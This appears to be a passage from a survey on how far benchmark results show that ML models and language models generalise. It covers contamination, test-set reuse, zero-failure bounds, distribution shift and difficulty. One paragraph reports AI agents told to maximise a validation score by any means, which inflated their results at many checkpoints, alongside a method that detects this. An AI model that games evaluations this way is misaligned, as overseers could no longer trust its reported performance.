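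Completion tests can err in both directions. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem from a 2025 contest, held after the model's release, it completed five of the 30 exactly. The endings of some problems are predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues more generally that a correct completion does not prove that the text was in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small model could complete were software licences and similar boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions. Conversely, a model may have learned a paraphrase of a problem and be unable to recite the original. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that statistical detectors also become unreliable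 after further training.

### Chess positions from familiar to random

Another approach is to vary how familiar the problems are, which avoids the question of exactly what a model has seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked language models for the best move in three kinds of position, with 500 of each. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second kind came from ten random moves by each side, and none of them appeared in the database. For the third kind, they placed pieces on the board at random.

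The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a model that had learned them would break them no more often on an unfamiliar board. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the second kind and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Both models ran with the lowest available amount of reasoning, and developers have since released stronger models.

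Notation errors explain some of this. Pleiss and colleagues counted moves in invalid notation as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers, almost half of its moves counted as illegal. Only 0.47% of Gemini's answers had this problem, so excluding them barely changes its result. The quality of the legal moves also fell on unfamiliar boards, but that is weaker evidence because the three kinds of position were not equally difficult. Even a specialised chess engine, which never made an illegal move, lost between 4 and 54 hundredths of a pawn per move, depending on the kind of position.

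More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, but the loss on scattered positions remained about 25 times that on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues treat success on familiar positions as a sign of memorisation, but their data cannot confirm this, because a model could also calculate its moves there. The rise in illegal moves supports the narrower conclusion that in 2026 a model could appear to know the rules of chess on positions like those in its training data and still fail to apply them elsewhere.

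### Many attempts at one test set

A test set can lose its independence even if none of its problems enter the training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies that each solve 95% of all problems, and tries them on the same 100 test problems. Each policy has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of getting all 100 right. If the policies err independently, around six will have perfect scores. If the developer publishes one of those, its score will be perfect even though it fails on 5% of all problems.

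Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a standard limit on this effect. If the selection can only end in one of $M$ policies fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on $n$ test problems differs from the true rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every one of them. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With $M = 10{,}000$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 25 percentage points. Real contestants also adapt to earlier scores, which the formula does not allow for when $M$ counts only the policies they submitted.

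In practice the damage is usually much smaller. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that researchers have reused the image benchmark ImageNet for years, yet the ranking of models on newly collected images was very close to the old one. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings such as the learning rate by their effect on the test score. This raised the scores on all five benchmarks, but often by less than the variation from other random choices, and it left the rankings essentially unchanged.

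Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can contain little information about the peculiarities of one test set. They had AI agents develop models with feedback from a reused validation set, compressed each agent's method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and gave the prompt to a fresh agent. The new agent could largely match the original's performance. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt, so the procedure can also detect inflated results. It identified all of them and wrongly flagged 9% of the results that were not inflated.

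A fresh test set is the more usual check, but collecting one can introduce small differences from the original, which may explain a lower score. The theory of test-set reuse is also less reassuring than the empirical record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes an attack that makes a reused test set misleading even when the attacker sees only new leaderboard records. Stable rankings help identify the better model, but they do little to support the claim that a policy makes no mistakes, since inflation of one percentage point is enough to undermine it.

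### The Oracle Performance Gap

If unseen problems are the harder test of a policy, training directly on the test problems ought to bring a clear advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found almost none for language models trained by reinforcement learning. They call a model trained on the test set an oracle, and define the Oracle Performance Gap as

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

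where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the oracle's accuracy on the test set and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy, on the same test set, of a model trained on the ordinary training set. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from healthcare exams.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Trained on the training set (%) | Trained on the test set (%) | OPG (%) |
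|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Results were similar with a smaller model, where no gap was above about 1%, and with a second training algorithm, a Llama model and three other sets of reasoning questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a test set no longer measures generalisation just because it is unseen.

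They contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.20% after fine-tuning on the test set and 42.00% after fine-tuning on training problems with worked solutions, a relative gap of 34.58%. But the model scored 68.80% before any of this training, so fine-tuning on either dataset made it worse, and the gap partly reflects how much harm each dataset did.

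The oracle in the reinforcement-learning experiment was trained on the MATH test set but still got 26% of those problems wrong. A model that had memorised them would score close to 100%, so the training evidently did not store the answers. The gap of zero shows that seeing the test problems gave no advantage under this method, but it does not show how the model solved the ones it got right.

A gap of zero may mean that the policy has generalised completely. If it has learned everything its training set can teach about a domain, practice on the test set will add nothing. A network that learned breadth-first search from one set of mazes would have a gap of zero even if the mazes were a good benchmark. We therefore cannot use the gap to distinguish a poor benchmark from an excellent learner.

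The training may also have mostly drawn out abilities that the model already had. Training on 10% of the MATH training set raised the 7B model's score by 4.84 points to 73.64%, compared with a gain of 5.24 points from the whole set. If a small sample of almost any suitable problems has the same effect, the choice of training set hardly matters. Contamination may contribute too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of this model, could complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, and MATH-500 is drawn from the MATH test set. Chen and colleagues argue against leakage because their trained models clearly outperformed the untrained one. But random rewards also raised a related model's score on contaminated problems, so that improvement does not rule out leakage.

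Because of this ambiguity, the case against the benchmarks depends more on the stress tests in the same study. In one, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. The models' average scores were nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%, but on the hardest level the others trailed the model trained on that level by an average of 9.12 points.

For the distribution test, they grouped 44,785 problems by the similarity of their embeddings and trained a model on the 2,000 nearest to the centre of one group. They then tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from that centre. Compared with the untrained 7B model, it gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25 on the next three, and lost 2.50 on the farthest. That loss amounts to two problems, so on its own it is weak evidence that training did harm. The steady decline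 across all five sets is more convincing, and it also appeared with the smaller model.

In the counterfactual test, Chen and colleagues changed a mathematical rule and told the model to use the new one. In one problem, for instance, addition and subtraction might come before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.80% on a standard set and 41.20% on the altered one. In the case they describe in detail, the model ignored the new order of operations and used the usual one. They call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning.

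The result is less decisive than that, because the model applied the new rule correctly in 41.20% of cases, which recitation cannot explain. Failing to set aside a familiar rule is also different from never having learned it, and people who know arithmetic well would make some of the same mistakes. The test does show that a model's accuracy on unseen standard problems can greatly overstate its ability to reason from an unfamiliar premise.

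### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are the cleanest unseen tests available, because nobody has solved them and so there is no answer to leak. If a system writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the proof can be checked without an answer key.

If a policy correctly proves an open problem, it can't have recalled a stored answer, and nobody needs to search the training data to establish this. It also can't have retrieved a near copy, because a proof that close would already have settled the problem. Little-known problems need more care, because a list of open problems can include one that somebody has solved in an obscure paper, and only a thorough search of the literature would reveal it.

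A system could still produce a new proof by recombining material from its training data. The definitions, techniques and partial results that a new proof draws on are mostly in print, and the system may have seen all of them. Human mathematicians also work from published material, so this is no reason to discount the achievement. But the system may depend on having the right material in its training data, and fail on a problem that needs a different kind.

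A machine-checked proof is also stronger evidence about the proof than about the system that produced it. Lean accepts a valid proof whether the system found it on the first attempt or after a million failures, and whether or not a person helped.

The successes may also be selected from a larger set of attempts. Suppose a system tries 1,000 open problems and solves 90. That would be far stronger evidence against memorisation than 100% on a school mathematics benchmark. But it would not be a perfect score, and we would not know which of the other 910 problems were beyond the system's methods and which it might have solved on another attempt.

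## What a perfect score shows in numbers

A policy that fails on 1% of problems has a 37% chance of getting a perfect score on a 100-problem test. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a range of failure rates, and a short calculation gives the upper end of that range.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a tester draws $n$ problems independently from one distribution, and the policy fails on a fraction $p$ of the problems in that distribution. It gets any one problem right with probability $1-p$, and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The value of $p$ at which a perfect score has only a 5% chance is

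$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After a perfect score, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this limit. This means that a policy with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests.

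Whether the limit is low enough depends on how people will use the policy. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. In a long task, one wrong step may make the whole task fail. If each step fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing all $k$ steps is $(1-p)^k$.

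| Problems solved, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit | Chance of 100 correct steps at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 97% |

The first row shows 5% because, at the limit for $n$ problems, the chance of getting another $n$ right is always 5%.

The error bars that researchers usually report hide the uncertainty left by a perfect score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula, $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$ for an observed accuracy $\hat\theta$, gives zero when $\hat\theta = 1$. They recommend other intervals, including a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 100 correct answers, that method gives a 95% probability that the failure rate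 is below 2.92%, and a probability of 101/201, or about one half, that the next 100 answers will all be correct. These results depend heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1, ends up 99% sure that it is zero after the same 100 correct answers.

A count of zero also doesn't measure how close the policy came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful output. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

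### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the problems are independent, but in real tests they can be far from it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error in Miller's data, to about what 1,000 independent questions would give. If the questions in each group are always all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation. With 100 problems in ten such groups, a perfect score only limits the failure rate to 26%.

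Miller's correction estimates the dependence from how scores vary within each group. A perfect score has no variation, so the corrected standard error is zero too, and the tester has to judge the dependence from how the problems were made. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, an evaluator made no false admissions on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Counting each component separately under each test regime gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper uses that count only descriptively and bases its safety decision on the 20 components.

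Choosing the policy with the best test score inflates that score, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also warns. Developers often choose this way among checkpoints, the copies of a network that they save during training. Replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20 corrects the bound for a choice among 20 checkpoints, and raises it from 2.95% to 5.8% after 100 correct answers.

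Repeated repairs cause a similar problem. A developer who fixes each failure and restarts the count will eventually see 100 correct answers in a row, even if none of the fixes works. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. It limits the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, leaving aside known kinds that the developer can fix or plan for.

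The bound also applies only to the network that was tested. Training starts from random weights, so the same method can produce a different policy each time. A conclusion about the method has to be based on the number of training runs, not the number of problems. If five runs all produce policies with perfect scores, up to 45% of future runs could still produce a policy that falls short of one. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net, the best of the networks in its original study. They used newly generated mazes, so choosing the best network doesn't bias their score, but the score doesn't show what another training run would produce.

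Finally, a single total can hide weak evidence about particular kinds of problem. If a policy solves 1,000 problems, 100 of each of ten kinds, the limit of 0.30% applies to the average over that mix. For any one kind the limit is 2.95%, which matters more to someone who uses the policy mainly on that kind. Bowyer and colleagues argue for analysing each sub-task separately. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a policy solves both problems in a category of two, its failure rate in that category could still be as high as 78%. Drug-safety specialists have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can apply the rule of three to each age or gender group separately.

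### Problems from another distribution

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound covers only the distribution that the test sampled. DT-Net solved all 1,000 test mazes, which puts its average failure rate over the ten sizes below 0.30% with 95% confidence, but only for loop-free mazes that start at a dead end. On 9 by 9 mazes with freely placed starts, it failed 28% of the time, more than 90 times that limit.

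The two figures are consistent because the test with 1,000 mazes could not have included a start with more than one open neighbour. If one maze in ten came from the distribution with free starts, the overall failure rate would be at least 2.8%. Ten mazes from that distribution would probably have exposed the fault, because DT-Net had only a 3.7% chance of solving all ten.

A tester who knows how the test distribution differs from the one in use can sometimes correct for the difference, and Li and colleagues extend their method to such cases. But no correction can provide evidence about problems that the test could not have included.

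There is a general theorem about moving from one distribution to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had in mind cases such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone new. They consider a rule $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes, from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the learner could have produced. Call the distribution with the known results the source, $S$, and the one where the rule will be used the target, $T$. The error on the target satisfies

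$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the rule's error on the source, which the zero-failure bound can limit. The middle term measures the difference between the two distributions. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total of source error and target error that any one rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

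The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule with the lowest joint error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the middle term. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

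The corridor example shows why the result is rarely useful here. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only "always move right" and "move towards the exit", every source corridor has its exit on the right, and a tenth of the target corridors have it on the left. Both rules have zero source error. They never disagree on the source and disagree on a tenth of the target, so the middle term is 0.1. Moving towards the exit is always correct, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is therefore 10% for both rules, although "always move right" fails in 10% of target corridors and "move towards the exit" never fails. Source error is the only part of the bound that depends on the rule, so the bound can't distinguish between two rules with perfect source scores.

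The bound becomes far too pessimistic with a larger set of rules. A flexible network could also learn a rule that agrees with the principle in all corridors of up to 50 cells but goes the wrong way in all longer ones. If the source contains only the shorter corridors and the target only the longer ones, the middle term is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Yet both of the original rules would solve all the longer corridors with exits on the right.

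Estimating the terms is also hard. Ben-David and colleagues show that unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the middle term, but this adds a sampling term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of inputs from each distribution, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$. The VC dimension measures flexibility: it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. DT-Net has about 780,000 weights. If we take that number as $d$ for illustration, 100 million inputs from each distribution give a sampling term of about 2.2, when an error rate can't exceed 1. As for $\lambda$, estimating it requires correct answers on the target distribution, and anyone who has those can simply test the policy there.

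### Comparing the principle with a shortcut

The failure-rate bound is an upper limit on how often a policy may fail on the test distribution, but it doesn't show which rule the policy follows. To use the score as evidence between two hypotheses about that rule, we can calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

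A policy that has learned the principle gets a perfect score with probability 1, while a policy that has learned a shortcut gets one only if the shortcut and the principle agree on every problem in the test. If they agree on a fraction $a$ of the problems that the test's generator produces, they agree on all of 100 independent problems with probability $a^{100}$.

| Agreement between shortcut and principle | Expected separating inputs in 100 problems | Chance of a perfect score with the shortcut | Likelihood ratio in favour of the principle |
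|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.00003 | about 38,000 |
| 98% | 2 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would now be almost certain of the principle in the first case and about 88% sure of it in the second. In the third case, with the longer corridors, the odds would still be even no matter how many problems the test had.

Once the test set exists, finding the separating inputs is better than estimating how many there should be. If the shortcut always gives the same answer to the same problem, one correctly answered separating input rules it out. If the policy might be guessing, more are needed. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a guessing policy would get five separating inputs right about once in 1,000 tries. In a set of 100 questions, the other 95 don't affect this comparison.

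Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar calculation for safety tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. If 520 prompts produce none, that is very weak evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Kaur compares this with an imagined procedure that succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure of that procedure would be as informative as about 4,400 of the prompts, but it would be no evidence if the procedure succeeded equally often against both models.

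### Severe tests

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses included in it. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) discusses an example in which one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. The likelihood ratio favouring "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" is then infinite, but one swan is hardly a test of the 90% figure. Similarly, a perfect score on unseen problems can completely rule out a lookup table without testing whether the policy has learned the principle.

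Mayo proposes a stricter requirement, that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. The same data can test one claim severely and another barely at all. After 100 correct answers, the claim that the failure rate on the test distribution is below 2.95% has passed with a severity of 95%, because a policy with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Perfect results on 100 longer corridors give no such support to the claim that a policy has learned to find the exit, because a policy that had learned to move right instead would also have passed.

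Mayo also counts the search that produced a result as part of the test. The likelihood ratio for a chosen checkpoint is the same whether the developer tried one checkpoint or 20, but trying 20 makes it much more likely that at least one will pass without having learned the principle.

The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers objected that no general theory could ever pass by this standard. One can always say that the theory is right about the experiment and wrong elsewhere, or that some rival predicts the same results. Mayo (2010), in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, replies that such a rival is "rigged", because it is defined to fit the results of any test the theory passes. Anyone who accepted the argument would have to reject every true hypothesis too, so it is an unreliable way to reason.

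Mayo's reply is sound against a rival such as "the policy follows the principle on every problem anyone will ever test and fails on the rest". But training could produce the rule "always move right", which agrees with the principle on 100% of the longer corridors. A policy that follows this rule would move away from the exit in a corridor with its exit on the left, and Mayo's reply gives no reason to dismiss the rule before testing the policy on such a corridor.

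van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, raise a more practical difficulty: without naming the alternatives, it is unclear when a test is stringent. A single white swan is enough if the alternative is that all swans are black, but deciding between 90% and less than 80% takes a large sample. Mayo answers that the alternative is always the denial of the claim, within a statistical model. That works for a failure rate, where the alternatives are simply the higher rates. It is much harder to apply to "the policy has learned the principle", because the denial covers every other rule that training might have produced, and nobody has a list of those rules or their probabilities.

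Mayo's account of how physicists tested Einstein's theory of gravity suggests that ruling out rival explanations one at a time is a workable approach. The 1919 eclipse observations agreed with Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, but many other explanations would have saved Newton's theory, and some of them fitted the data better. Physicists tested and rejected each one separately. For a policy, this would mean working out which shortcuts the training data would have allowed and including test inputs that separate each one from the general principle. Such a test can still miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of. DT-Net's dependence on dead-end starts, for example, went unnoticed until Knutson and colleagues varied the start.

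## What makes a test set harder, and how that differs from other distribution shifts

People call problems harder when their solutions take more steps, when teachers or experts rate them as harder, or when other models more often get them wrong. These measures often disagree, so anyone who claims that a policy solved "harder" problems needs to state which one they used. A test set can be harder by all three measures and still resemble the training problems in every way that a shortcut depends on.

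### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is a count taken from the problem itself, such as the number of cells in a maze or moves in the shortest solution to a puzzle. A tester can calculate it without consulting a person or running a policy.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used six human measures of difficulty across four sets of questions: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and number of reasoning steps. It added a seventh, based on how well models predict a question's answer after training on increasing amounts of data. Llama-2-70b, a large language model, did worse on harder questions by each of these measures. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a set of questions that is hard by one measure could be an ordinary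 mix of easy and hard questions by another.

A third approach uses the results of many test takers. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. In its one-parameter form, also called the Rasch model, the probability that test taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(r_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

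where $\theta_j$ is the test taker's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. For two language models and three questions, the formula gives:

| | Question with β = −1 | Question with β = 1 | Question with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model with θ = 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Researchers estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties by finding the values that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, this ranks the questions in the same order as counting how many models got each one wrong. A two-parameter version also allows some questions to be more informative about ability than others (*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, 2026). The estimates need a lot of data, and difficulties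 based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on large samples of people (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026).

The one-parameter formula assumes that a model is always more likely to solve an easy question than a hard one, which is in dispute here. In each row of the table, the probability of a correct answer falls as the question gets harder. The formula therefore cannot describe a policy that does better on hard questions than on easy ones. It also cannot give a finite ability estimate for a policy with a perfect score, because raising $\theta$ always makes a perfect score more probable.

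### Training on one level and testing on another

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the one-parameter model to six datasets, using public results from more than 4,300 language models on each. They compared the estimated difficulties with human measures of difficulty using rank correlation. This is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

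The highest correlation with estimated difficulty was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, the set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for the models. The estimates do capture something general about language models, because newer models that weren't used to make them were also less accurate on questions with higher estimated difficulty.

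Kordi and colleagues next divided each dataset into ten equal bands by difficulty. They trained seven models on one band at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared each model's scores with its scores before training. The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, sometimes turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest band did well on other easy bands, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle bands upwards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

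Hase and colleagues had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They measured what they call the Supervision Gap Recovered,

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

where all three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none. If the accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, the easy questions have recovered 80% of the gap. For Llama-2-70b the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It dropped when the gap in difficulty was very wide: on college science questions, one method recovered 74% with eighth-grade training questions and 57% with third-grade ones.

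The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compare training with no training. Suppose accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training, 50.9% after easy training and 51% after hard training. Easy training then recovers 90% of the gap but raises accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Kordi and colleagues could not calculate this ratio within a band, because they left out each model's score on the questions it had trained on.

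The measures of difficulty differ too. Kordi and colleagues argue that some of the questions people find hardest are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard look better than it is. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. Hase and colleagues also compared only two groups, easy and hard, while Kordi and colleagues used ten.

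The amount of training may also matter. Hase and colleagues used about ten examples in a prompt, or 160 training questions, and they think this drew out knowledge the model already had. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights over five passes through a band, and this kind of training can also damage existing abilities.

Later studies have not settled which difficulty is best for training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 34 billion weights on the three easier levels of MATH. It scored 32.2% on a test covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% after training on all five. They improved the results by training a second model to judge solutions to easy problems, because this model could also pick out better solutions to hard ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after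 reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, but only 24.9% after reinforcement learning on every level. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason for such conflicts, which is that the best training difficulty rises with the strength of the model before training. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned from a stronger model's feedback. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones gave scores less than two points apart, but a varied mixture generally did better than either.

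When a language model is said to be trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, "trained" usually refers only to the last stage of training. The model's earlier training on web text probably included hard problems, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it included their test questions.

### Harder problems and different problems

A change in difficulty is one of several ways in which a test set can differ from the training set. The corridor levels, where a figure has to reach an exit that was always on the right in training, can illustrate the others:

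| What changes | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | The corridor is longer |
| Layout | The exit is at the left-hand end |
| Frequency | Exits on the left, one in a thousand in training, make up half of the test |
| Goal | The figure must collect a key instead of reaching the exit |
| Wording | The policy receives a written description instead of a picture |
| Rules | Each move takes the figure two cells |

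A test can combine these changes, but success with one does not imply success with another. DT-Net handled a change in difficulty (larger mazes) but often failed after a change in layout (a different starting position). A change in frequency can cause failures even when the test contains no new kind of problem. For example, a policy that always moves right would fail on only one in a thousand training levels but on half of the test levels.

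In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) directly compared a change in difficulty with a change in format. Each task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job when some of its steps can overlap. They wrote each task in plain language, as a graph and as computer code, so that the same procedure solves all three versions. When they trained language models only on simpler tasks, most training methods also improved accuracy on more complex tasks in the same format, but accuracy in other formats barely changed or even fell. Lin and colleagues call the two kinds of generalisation "orthogonal". A test of harder tasks in one format would have missed the weakness in the others.

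"Harder" can cover different kinds of change. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides harder mathematics problems into those that need more work with a familiar method, those that combine separately learned skills, and those that need a new strategy. An example of the first kind is counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Training Qwen models clearly helped with the first kind, helped only a little with the second, and made little or no difference with the third. Strictly speaking, a difficulty axis covers only the first kind.

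The planning tasks show how a shortcut can still work on a harder test set. The principle is to find every chain of steps from start to finish and take the one that lasts longest. A policy trained only on jobs in which each step must wait for the one before could instead learn the shortcut of adding up the times along a single chain.

| Harder set | Easier set |
|---|---|
| Thirty steps, each waiting for the one before | Mowing a lawn in five steps, two of which can overlap |
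| Correct answer: the sum of all thirty times | Correct answer: 85 minutes |
| Shortcut's answer: the same sum | Shortcut's answer: 75 minutes |
| No separating input | A separating input |

The lawn task comes from Lin and colleagues. A person must get the mower out (5 minutes), check the fuel (5 minutes) and the parts (15 minutes), then start the mower (5 minutes) and mow (60 minutes). The longer chain goes through the parts check and takes 85 minutes. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on plain-language tasks followed only the chain through the fuel check and answered 75.

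### A network that solved hard Sudokus and failed easy ones

We can reasonably assume that a person who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones, because people usually learn the easy ones first. That assumption fails for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network with 27 million weights that works on a puzzle in repeated rounds. After training on variants of 1,000 extremely hard Sudokus, it solved 55% of new ones that were equally hard.

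Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave the network Sudokus with only one row or one cell blank. On the hard puzzles, the network never changed the right solution in later rounds once it had reached it. On these easy ones, it often found the solution in the first rounds and then replaced it with a wrong one. It stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In a few cases it never found the solution, even with a single blank cell. The network has to output the whole grid, so it can also get the given digits wrong.

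An earlier analysis found no problem with the network's stability on the hard puzzles, but by the same measure the network did poorly on easy ones.

Ren and Liu trace the fault to the training. The method adjusts the weights for each round separately, so every round learns to solve an extremely hard puzzle in one go. The training set contained no nearly complete puzzles. Partial solutions appeared only when the network's own earlier rounds produced them, which was too late in training for it to learn to leave a finished grid alone. A grid with one blank cell is trivial for a person, but it differed more from the training puzzles than the hard test puzzles did.

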